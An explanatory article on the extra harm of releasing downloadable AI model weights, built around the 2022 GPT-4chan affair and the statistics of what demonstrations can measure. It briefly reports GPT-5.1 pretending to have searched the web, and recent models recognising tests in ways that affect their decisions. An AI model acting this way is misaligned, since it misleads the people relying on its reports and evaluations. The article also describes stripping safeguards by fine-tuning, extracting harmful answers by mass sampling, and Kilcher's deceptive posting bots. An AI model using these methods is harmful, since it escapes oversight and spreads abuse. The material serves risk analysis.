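# Harm from releasing downloadable AI models, beyond what public demonstrations show

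## What a demonstration, hosted access and a download each give the public

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights the public can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers now publish the weights of even very large models. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released those of a model with a trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A week later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released those of its flagship, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

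Most people never download a model's weights. They know the model from examples its developer chose to publish, from a video, or from a web page where they can type something in. These are all public demonstrations, which show what the model does without releasing its weights. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can copy the model, run it in private and change it, and the developer cannot see or stop this.

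### Weights, running and further training

A trained model is a file of numbers. These numbers start out more or less arbitrary. The developer runs huge quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts the numbers a little whenever the output misses the target. For leading models this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide.

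Running a model means loading its file into a computer's memory and calculating an output from an input. A language model calculates a likely next fragment from the text so far, adds it to the end and repeats. The calculation doesn't require a connection to the developer, so a user can do a private run, which means using a downloaded model on hardware that the user owns or rents.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, gives the example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training data lacked. People can also merge several models into one, or compress a model so that it needs less memory. All this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and people can share the altered models.

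After its initial training, a language model tends to continue whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers therefore add refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so its effect is included in the download. Many hosted services also run filters, separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns, but these stay on the provider's servers. Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove safeguards much more easily from a downloaded model than from a hosted one.

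People usually download models from model hubs, which are websites that store and distribute models, such as Hugging Face and Civitai. A model's page on Hugging Face has a description (the "model card"), a list of files and a discussion board, so finding and downloading a model takes only a few clicks.

### From published examples to an open download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Five forms of access matter to an outsider who wants to know what a model can do.

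**Published examples or a video** show outsiders only what the developer has chosen, without letting them use the model. Solaiman notes that such material can be cherry-picked, for instance by showing only animals or human silhouettes, which leaves viewers with little idea of how an image model would depict people. The public knew about Google's image generator Imagen in this way at a time when outsiders could not use it.

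A **hosted trial page** lets visitors supply their own inputs. ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and many small research pages work this way. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Hosting a HF Space for Ultra-Large Language Models*, a research team asked how to set up a page where visitors could generate text with a 6-billion-parameter model that needed about 24 GB of graphics memory. Whoever supplies the machine for such a page receives every request and can record it, filter it, swap the model for another or close the page. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that an interface can conceal layers such as content filters. A visitor therefore tests the model together with anything the provider has added, and may attribute to the model caution that comes from a filter.

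A **programming interface** (API) connects the user's own software to the provider's servers, so an outsider can send thousands of systematic requests or build a product on the answers. Some providers also offer fine-tuning through the interface, though the weights never leave their machines. The provider knows which account sent each request. It can cap the rate of requests and block a user at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues describe. NTIA observes that people also get hosted models to produce answers their makers meant to prevent, but the provider has a record of the attempt and can change the system for everyone at once.

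With a **gated download**, the developer gives the model file to applicants it approves or who accept stated conditions. The developer knows who received the first copies but very little about what happens next. Because recipients can share the file, Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable systems, while granting that it still creates a barrier.

With an **open download**, the developer cannot control who uses the copies. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its programming interface on 23 October 2026, then published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For those twelve days, Moonshot could have cut off any user or withdrawn the model altogether. It can still do both on its own service, but not with downloaded copies.

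Some use of an open-weight model is still subject to oversight, because other companies can run the file on their servers and sell access to it. Meta released the weights of its Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* names seven firms that offer it through a programming interface. Those firms can monitor and block their customers much as Meta could, but they set their own rules, and a customer who dislikes those rules can download the file instead.

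People have good reasons to want a model they can download. A hospital or a bank can process confidential records without sending them to a third party. A researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, whereas a hosted model may change without notice. Bengio and colleagues add that communities that could never afford to train a model can adapt one to a minority language. These benefits come from the same properties that worry critics. The developer can't see the requests sent to a downloaded model, whether they come from a hospital or a fraudster, and no one has found a way to publish a model file that gives this privacy only to legitimate users.

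### "Open-weight" and "open source"

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source". Bengio and colleagues consider "open-weight" more accurate for most of these models, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code or data, and some attach restrictive licences. In this usage, open-weight models are all those whose weights the public can download, including the few that are open source.

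The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says people must be free to use an open-source system for any purpose without seeking permission, and to study, modify and share it. For an AI system, the developer must release the training code, the weights, all the training data it can legally share and a detailed description of the rest. According to the organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition on existing models found that Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2, met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The organisation stresses that these results do not certify any model.

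Moonshot's models are open-weight in the narrower sense. NVIDIA's catalogue lists the training data for the earlier Kimi K3 as undisclosed. Metro Libre reports that the licence of Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. That condition alone conflicts with the first of the four freedoms.

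The distinction between open-source and open-weight models matters less for harm than the heated argument over the terms suggests. Anyone with the weights can run and fine-tune the model, and someone with bad intentions doesn't need the training data. Its absence mostly hampers people who want to inspect the model. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, complains that outsiders cannot investigate an open-weight model nearly as fully as an open-source one. Licence terms are also a weak substitute for control. They give a developer grounds to sue a company that breaks them, but NTIA notes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce, and a licence doesn't let the developer see what people run privately.

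### The hardware for a private run

Whether a member of the public can run a downloaded model depends first on memory, and a rough estimate takes one multiplication:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is the basic unit of computer storage. Developers commonly train models with two or four bytes for each number. Anyone can then round the numbers so that each takes one byte or half a byte, with some loss of quality. The table applies the formula to a model with 6 billion parameters and to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion.

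| Bytes per parameter | 6 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 GB | 11,200 GB |
| 2 | 12 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 1 | 6 GB | 2,800 GB |
| ½ | 3 GB | 1,400 GB |

Actual file sizes match the estimate. The Hugging Face page for EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b*, a language model with about 6 billion parameters, lists a full-precision file of 24.2 GB. EleutherAI's version with two bytes per parameter is 12.1 GB, and hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit*, which uses one byte per parameter, is 6.18 GB.

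Running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone, by a rule of thumb that Solaiman and colleagues use. The 6-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. At half a byte per parameter it needs under 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A graphics card matters mainly for speed. According to one answer in the Hugging Face thread *Memory use of GPT-J-6B*, a user whose card is too small can run the model on the computer's main processor, but very slowly. That may be fast enough for someone who wants a few pages of text.

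The largest models of 2026 need far more memory, at least 1,400 GB for Kimi K3.1 Pro even at half a byte per parameter. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot itself trained the earlier Kimi K3 to work with weights stored at that size, in a four-bit format. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a network of 896 specialised parts, or "experts". The model uses 16 of them for each fragment of text, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the amount of calculation but saves little memory, because the next fragment may need different experts and all of them have to be kept available.

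With the 20% allowance, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need twelve of NVIDIA's H200 server processors, which hold 141 GB each. Solaiman and colleagues gave a price of roughly $32,000 per processor in early 2025, and at that price the processors alone would cost about $384,000. Full fine-tuning needs even more memory. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's older Llama 3.1, Solaiman and colleagues give a figure of 3,250 GB, compared with 810 GB for the weights at two bytes per parameter.

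Few individuals will buy such equipment, but they can rent it. Hyperstack's *Kimi K3* (2026), a cloud company's technical guide to the model, includes a notice that NVIDIA's newer B300 processors would be available on demand from August. Renting again involves a third party, because the cloud company knows who pays the bill, though the model's developer still can't see how the model is used. NTIA expects large and heavily used models to depend on commercial data centres more often than small ones do, and legal measures such as takedown requests can be directed at those data centres.

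The boundary between models that run on desktop computers and those that need a data centre is also shifting. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Llama 3.1, and Meta says it runs on two linked Mac Studios, which are desktop computers. Hardware still limits who can run the most capable downloads, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, in private, but it hardly limits who can run models of a few billion parameters.

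People who tried Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's interface in October 2026 could learn how it answered on Moonshot's servers, under Moonshot's rules. Anyone who downloaded the same model in November can keep it permanently, alter it, and give it to people who never saw the original. The download may therefore lead to harm that the demonstration did not reveal.

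## The GPT-4chan release of June 2022

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, gave the public both a demonstration of a language model and the model itself. He trained the model to write like users of the notorious message board 4chan, let it post there without telling anyone, and then put its weights on Hugging Face. The company first had the trial widget on the model's page switched off, and closed the download soon afterwards. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. Kilcher, Hugging Face and the critics argued mostly in public, so their views on what the download added are on record.

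### The model and the bots

4chan is a website where people post anonymously. Its busiest board, /pol/ ("politically incorrect"), receives around 150,000 posts a day according to The Next Web, many of them racist, antisemitic or misogynist. Researchers had collected about three and a half years of these posts, from 2016 to 2019, and published them online. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the total at 134.5 million posts.

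Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model, on that collection. He built the board's thread structure into the system so the model could reply within a conversation as well as copy its tone. He named it GPT-4chan after OpenAI's GPT models (GPT-4 came out the following year). The project took about three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who wrote an account of the affair for The Gradient (2022).

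Kilcher then connected the model to a program that posted on /pol/ automatically. The first bot ran for 48 hours. Its posts carried the flag of the Seychelles because Kilcher had made his connection appear to come from there, and users soon noticed that someone from a small island country was posting at all hours in every thread. Some suspected a bot, others a team of people or a government agent. Empty replies gave the bot away. People on /pol/ often reply with only a picture, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not attach a picture.

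Most users missed the nine other bots that Kilcher had been running alongside the first for the last 24 hours. Together the bots posted more than 15,000 times, over 10% of all posts on the board that day. Kilcher adjusted them and ran them for one more day. By the time he stopped, they had made over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

### What Kilcher published

On 3 June he released a video about the project, a website where anyone could try the model, code for running it on a server, and the weights. The weights were on a Hugging Face page that also had a widget for trying the model. His Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, posted as ykilcher, linked to all of these and to the collection of posts.

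Kilcher did not release the program that ran the bots, which he told The Verge was "engineering-wise the hard part" (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*, 2022). He also kept the logs of the bots' exchanges with 4chan users private, but offered them to researchers who wrote to him. Kurenkov points out that Kilcher could have handled the weights the same way.

Kilcher warned in the model card that the output would very likely be offensive. He strongly recommended that nobody deploy the model without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits on scope and duration. He said he had kept to limits himself, telling Vice, "I limited the time and amount of the postings" (*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, 2022). However, people who downloaded the public weights did not have to follow his recommendation.

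### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face knew the release was coming because Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks beforehand, as a member of its staff later acknowledged. Its engineers were working on a feature to "gate" models, but the feature wasn't ready, and nobody asked him to wait for it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found that the company had no content policy at the time, only terms of service from May 2021 that let it remove any content it had a concern about.

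Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, pointed out on Twitter on 3 June that Hugging Face was hosting the model. By 6 June she and others were objecting on the model's own discussion board, in *Decision to Post*, a thread opened by KCramer. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied there that the bot experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model available on two conditions. The video and the model card had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the trial widget had to be off to avoid making the model easier to use.

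Hugging Face disabled the demonstration but left the model available to download. This made some sense as a barrier for people without technical skills, who could no longer produce slurs by typing into a box on the company's site, but it did nothing to stop people who could run the model themselves. One commenter in the thread argued that the widget was less dangerous than the download because a visitor could generate only one message at a time with it, while someone with the weights could produce and spread many orders of magnitude more, as Kilcher had just done. Others asked why the download should stay open while the company finished its gate.

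On 7 June Delangue announced on Twitter that a first version of the gate was live. He wrote that the Paris team had started on it as soon as they woke up. In an article dated the same day, Vice reported that, according to Delangue, Hugging Face had gone further and blocked all downloads.

A staff member explained the company's reasoning in *Conditions for availability*, a second thread on the model's page. The company had weighed open and reproducible research against the spread of sexist, racist and similar content that directly hurts people. It also wanted to work with the developer, Kilcher, so it first asked him to change what he had published. When time ran out, it judged that the harm to people outweighed the value to research.

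Kilcher had opened this thread to ask what would make the model acceptable. He said he would accept warnings, registration or any other condition, though he worried about some possible wordings, such as a ban on all experiments with humans. Oakden-Rayner, his best-known critic, had proposed registration a few days earlier. But Hugging Face rejected that arrangement and blocked the model indefinitely, because it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research.

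Taken literally, that standard would rule out every gated download, but Hugging Face didn't apply it so widely. Gorwa and Veale describe how developers on the site kept gating other models by requiring people to accept a licence and hand over their contact details. Hugging Face evidently thought GPT-4chan had too little legitimate use to justify the leakage it tolerated with other gated models. The staff member who announced the block regretted that the company hadn't asked Kilcher to delay the release until it understood the trade-off better.

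In November 2025 the model's page still carried Hugging Face's notice *Access to this model has been disabled*. The notice describes it as misuse to generate harmful content with the model on websites that prohibit bots. Hugging Face wrote its first content policy in August 2022. According to Gorwa and Veale, the policy gave clear guidelines for comments and discussions but only invited feedback on how to treat models. In June 2023 the company revised the policy to put models, comments and discussions under one list of restrictions, which covers hate speech and content that promotes discrimination. Under the revised policy, staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

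### Downloads and copies

Kurenkov reports over 1,400 downloads before the block. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, put the number at 1,500 in a tweet of 7 June, and several news reports say only that it passed 1,000. The number of people who downloaded the model may be lower, because one person can download a file several times. The video had about 143,000 views when Kurenkov wrote, roughly a hundred for every download. Most people who heard of GPT-4chan knew it only from the video, the trial pages and the news.

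Nobody has published a breakdown of who the downloaders were. Kurenkov writes that they were "clearly" not academics intent on research, but he offers no evidence beyond the number of downloads. His guess is reasonable, since a YouTube video had just made the model famous, but the download count doesn't separate people who were curious or amused from those who were malicious.

People had also begun to post copies elsewhere. One user announced a copy on Reddit while Hugging Face was still asking for registration, and warned that the company might add more restrictions. The same user offered it on the model's discussion board to someone who could no longer get access through Hugging Face. By the time Kurenkov finished his article in mid-June, several people had put the model on other sites and were sharing links. One copy stored the model's numbers at half the original precision, so it needed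 less memory. Hugging Face could act only on its own pages. Someone who could edit the model card, presumably Kilcher, asked whether he might add a link to another source. A staff member thought he should not, because that would defeat the purpose of the block.

The Verge compared the case with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users taught Tay to repeat racist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours. The Verge argued that such a bot had once needed a large company and now needed one programmer. Microsoft ran Tay itself and could end the episode by switching it off. Kilcher switched off his bots just as easily, but he then gave away the model behind them.

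### The dispute over free access

Kilcher's most prominent critics accepted that there could be good reasons to train such a model. Oakden-Rayner wrote that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". She objected that Kilcher had used bots to experiment on people without their knowledge, on a forum popular with teenagers, and said no ethics board would have approved the experiment. But her main concern was that anyone could now download the model. Kilcher had already shown how to misuse it, and another user might run bots for longer than the few days he did.

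She proposed access controls like those in medicine, where researchers routinely share data that could harm patients if it leaked. Applicants register, describe their proposed research and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. For MIMIC, one of the collections she named, they must also pass a course in research ethics. She wanted Hugging Face to adopt something similar for GPT-4chan and use it as a template for other models that could do harm.

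Kilcher responded by asking her to name a concrete harm that came from the model's being available and that people could not cause with GPT-J, a simple database of swear words, or GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose weights were already public. He also argued that the model would be hard to use for harm. He told Vice that it was hard to make it produce anything targeted, and that without his bot program a user would still have to get past the logins that most websites require. Even 4chan had eventually blocked him. In a Twitter exchange, he granted that the effect of publishing more information "is never exactly zero", but he doubted that it was significant here.

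Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that waiting for a documented injury missed the point when the harm was so easy to foresee. Kurenkov compared Kilcher's position to releasing a malware toolkit and declaring it harmless a few days later because no one had yet reported an attack. He agreed that a person could build a hate-speech bot from GPT-J, but thought an already tuned model would save them work, particularly if they could program but knew little about AI. Both sides were in effect arguing about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

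Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who had opened the first thread, asked why Kilcher had not used GPT-3, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time and available only through hosted access. She thought that OpenAI would have banned him for trying, and that he had turned to GPT-J as a workaround. She told Vice that she found OpenAI's restrictions annoying and thought they distorted results, and she understood the impulse to push back. She still thought that Kilcher had "essentially invented a hate speech machine", used it 30,000 times and released it.

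If Cramer is right about OpenAI, GPT-4chan owed its existence to an earlier open release, that of GPT-J.

### The research value

Kilcher defended sharing the weights largely by citing the model's results on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many of which are easy to answer with a popular misconception. GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, and Kilcher said in his video that training on 4chan made a model measurably more truthful.

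Kurenkov disputed the claim. All three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test, and GPT-4chan did only slightly better than the other two. The extra training had probably removed some of the model's misconceptions and made its answers more random. The test counts a written answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so an irrelevant answer can pass. On this reading, the result reveals a weakness in the test and little about the model. Kilcher said this had been his point. Kurenkov had not seen him make it anywhere, though The Next Web and Mellor both credit Kilcher with suggesting that the test might be at fault.

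Either way, the finding had some value. Delangue cited it as a reason for keeping the model up. Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022), an essay otherwise hostile to the project, calls the finding a legitimate contribution to AI research. Researchers might also have used the model to generate examples for training hate-speech detectors. Kurenkov lists four earlier papers in which researchers built generators of hateful text for that sort of purpose, but none of them released a model trained to produce it.

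Kilcher told Vice that he had posted the model so that others could reproduce his results. Vee reports that critics replied that he could have made his point about the test without releasing the model. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were both public, so another laboratory could have repeated the training with enough time and computing power. A determined troll could have done the same, which limits what Hugging Face could achieve by removing the model.

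### The statement of 21 June

Two weeks after the block, Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and Stanford political scientist Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". It had 360 signatories by 5 July, including Yoshua Bengio, researchers at Google, Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI, and Antonis Papasavva, the lead author of the paper that introduced the collection of 4chan posts.

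Liang and Reich (2022) condemn Kilcher for using the model to post over 30,000 messages deceptively, without identifying it as a bot, on a board they link to white-supremacist violence. Their statement is about this deployment, although Vee describes it as censuring the model's release. They allow that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic text to detect or understand it, but they think the "decision to deploy this bot" fails any test of reasonableness. They use the word "release" once, when they report that Kilcher described the affair as a prank, and they never mention the weights, the downloads or Hugging Face. Some signatories surely disapproved of the download too, but signing the statement doesn't establish that they did.

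Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the statement, calling a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee questioned whether Liang and Reich's appeal to the norms of "the AI community" would work in practice, since most of the signatories belonged to universities and established companies, while anyone with some knowledge and a computer could now do what Kilcher had done. Kilcher was a YouTuber working outside any institution, and no ethics board had authority over him.

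### What became of the copies

Nobody appears to have publicly traced any harm, including harassment, to a downloaded copy of GPT-4chan. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, lists the affair as a single incident with two news reports, both from June 2022, and its page on Yannic Kilcher still showed only those in July 2026. *GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* (2025), a legal commentary in JURIST, again used the 15,000 posts that Kilcher's own bots had made in a day as its example of the model's output. Kilcher condemned the transphobic and other hateful messages that Oakden-Rayner received after criticising him, but nothing suggests that the model wrote them.

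There is a little evidence of more legitimate interest in the model. Kilcher said that after the block, many researchers were asking him to run evaluations on it. A company calling itself Cynthia Systems later wrote on the model's discussion board that it was backing up controversial models and exploring the use of GPT-4chan in a hate speech detector, but it reported no results.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence for Kilcher's view that the download changed little. A troll could write abuse by hand or use another model, and GPT-4chan was an awkward tool for attacking a chosen victim. But misuse could go undocumented, because a person using a downloaded copy leaves no record with Kilcher or Hugging Face, and the posts need not carry any sign of the model that wrote them. When ten bots produced a tenth of the traffic on /pol/, users worked out that one account was automated and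 mostly overlooked the other nine. According to Kurenkov, even the users who recognised a bot did not raise the possibility of a language model. They learned what had written the posts when Kilcher published his video.

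## What a public demonstration measures and what it leaves out

Kilcher's video and trial pages showed the public that GPT-4chan often answered harmless text with abuse. They did not establish how much abuse the downloaded copies would produce. A demonstration measures a sample of a model's outputs under particular conditions, and the result holds for those conditions.

A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The number of harmful outputs to expect depends on three quantities:

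expected harmful outputs = N × Σ q(x) h(x)

N is the total number of outputs. For each kind of prompt x, q(x) is its share of all the prompts people send, and h(x) is the chance that the model answers it harmfully. Σ means the sum over all kinds of prompt.

In a public demonstration, N is small. The prompts that the demonstrator or visitors choose determine q, and the unaltered model and any filters the provider has added determine h. Visitors also know that the provider may be recording what they type. People who download the model can change all three quantities, and nobody counts the outputs.

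Not every harmful output injures someone. A slur that only a tester reads does no damage, while one set of accurate instructions for a weapon could do a lot of damage. But any estimate of harm has to start from some idea of what the model will produce, and a demonstration is often the only evidence of that available to the public.

### Four trials of GPT-4chan

One commenter in KCramer's thread tried the demonstration of GPT-4chan four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. The commenter counted three of the four results as "off the rails" and inferred that maybe 20,000 of the 30,000 posts by Kilcher's bots were toxic.

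Simple proportion would give 22,500, so the commenter had rounded down. But four trials leave a lot to chance. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. At the low end is the rate p at which three or more toxic outputs in four would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.194

At the high end, three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

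1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.994

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. For 30,000 posts, that means between roughly 5,800 and 29,800 toxic ones.

Even this wide range holds only if the bots faced the same mix of prompts as the commenter's trials, which they didn't. The bots were replying to threads on /pol/, and the commenter acknowledged that those prompts were probably less neutral than the tweets. Hostile threads may well have drawn more abuse, but the four trials can't confirm that. Reading 400 of the bots' posts, chosen at random, would have given a good figure. If three quarters had been toxic, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points either way.

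The commenter's complaint still holds, because even at the low end, the model would answer bland text with something toxic nearly one time in five. The four trials revealed the problem, but they were far too few to estimate how many of the 30,000 posts had it.

### A thousand clean outputs

A demonstration that turns up nothing harmful is harder to interpret. Suppose visitors to a trial page generate 1,000 outputs and all of them are clean. If each output has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

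(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 1,000 clean outputs, the limit is about 0.3%.

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero events do not prove a treatment harmless. The guide also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Most public demonstrations would do badly on both thoroughness and follow-up.

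A limit of 0.3% allows up to 30,000 harmful outputs among 10 million private ones. Kilcher's bots made over 30,000 posts in a few days, so about 330 people doing the same would produce 10 million. The true number of harmful outputs might be zero, but 1,000 clean outputs aren't enough to tell zero from 30,000. To lower the limit to one in 10 million, someone would have to check 30 million outputs and find none harmful.

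A large company can rule out some rare misbehaviour, but not all of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI checked roughly 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT use after the release of GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers found none, but could rule out only those with a rate above about 0.003%. This limit is higher than the rule of three would give for 700,000 samples, because they counted on detecting a new behaviour in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times. Over 10 million outputs, a behaviour just under the limit would still occur almost 300 times.

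### Users who want harmful outputs

The 30,000 figure is based on the assumption that private users send the same mix of prompts as visitors to the trial page, but some people who download a model want harmful outputs.

Suppose a model writes a fraudulent email one in five times it is asked to, and produces nothing else harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 on the trial page asks for such an email, the overall harmful rate is 0.02%, and there is an 82% chance that 1,000 outputs will all be clean. The 0.3% limit is correct for visitors to the trial page, but it doesn't apply to a fraudster who downloads the model, sends only requests for fraudulent emails, and succeeds 20% of the time, nearly 70 times the limit.

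Testers can respond by sending harmful requests themselves, but a single answer to each may still mislead them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models. They first took one answer per request, built by always choosing the text fragment the model rated most likely. They then generated 10,000 answers to each request using the usual random sampling. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

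| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored the answers. Over 10,000 tries, even a rare mistake by the judge could make a request count as answered, so the right-hand column may be somewhat too high, but the gap is still very large. Two models that tied on one answer ended up ten points apart, and a tester who saw only one answer per request would have had no reason to prefer either.

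A provider that hosts a model may notice an account that repeats a harmful request thousands of times. When someone runs a downloaded model privately, no provider is watching, and the user can discard the failed attempts. The average success rate matters most for someone who wants to flood a forum with abuse, and much less for someone seeking dangerous instructions, who needs only one good answer.

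Harmful test prompts also don't measure how often ordinary use will go wrong. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had previously made its models misbehave, with a random sample of conversations. They took the opening of each sampled conversation, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%. Extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the challenging prompts produced no failures in that category for either model.

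Developers choose the prompts for their showcases, and critics choose the prompts for their collections of outrageous outputs, so neither kind of demonstration shows how often a model responds that way in ordinary use. A random sample of ordinary use does show this, but only for the people included in the sample.

Another complication is that recent models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts to classify, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every type of conventional test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally trying out what the model could do, as visitors to a demonstration do. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave better during one. But OpenAI's monitors flagged such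 recognition as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, than in simulated ordinary use. A demonstration in which a recent model produces nothing harmful is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the number of outputs suggests.

### Volume and automation

A commenter in KCramer's thread considered the GPT-4chan download more dangerous than the widget because it could be used to automate posting in large volumes. Kilcher's ten bots made about 15,000 posts in a day, or one every six seconds. A visitor who entered a prompt into the widget every minute for eight hours would get 480 posts. The bots produced about 30 times as many, which is less than the "many orders of magnitude" the commenter had in mind, but they did so without anyone entering prompts. Someone with more hardware could run many more bots.

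Running a model many times also makes rare outputs likely. An output with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each try has a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, and a chance of over 99.99% in 10 million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a test can miss failures that appear later. Users may send different prompts from the testers, or they may send many more. The paper addresses the second. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful output, then used the ten most dangerous prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. In misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, their prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

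Developers could use such a method to learn more from a small trial. However, it assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, so it can't correct for a change in who writes the prompts. That change is the more serious problem for a model that anyone can download.

### Other software

A trial page shows text to a person, who decides what to do with it, but a downloaded model can pass its output straight to another program. Kilcher's bot program turned GPT-4chan's text into posts, and other programs can let a model send email, run code or search the web. Code that deletes files is only text on a trial page, but it does damage if a connected program runs it.

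Connected software also changes what a model writes. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service. These errors occurred when OpenAI was testing its own model for its own product. The developer of a downloadable model doesn't know which programs people will connect to it, and some of those programs don't exist yet.

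An unreleased model tested with live software may do the damage that the test was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to imitate the software's responses. When the second model had access to the original conversation, the code and past responses, a third model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair did no better than chance. Williams and colleagues caution that their results may not hold when a model gains substantially new tools.

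### Altered versions and later use

Fine-tuning can also change h, the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt, by changing the model itself rather than the software around it. Before June 2022, a demonstration of GPT-J would have shown a general-purpose text generator. Even a very large sample of its outputs wouldn't have measured the behavior of GPT-4chan, which didn't exist until Kilcher made it by fine-tuning GPT-J. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and a demonstration of the original model's refusals then no longer describes the model they are running.

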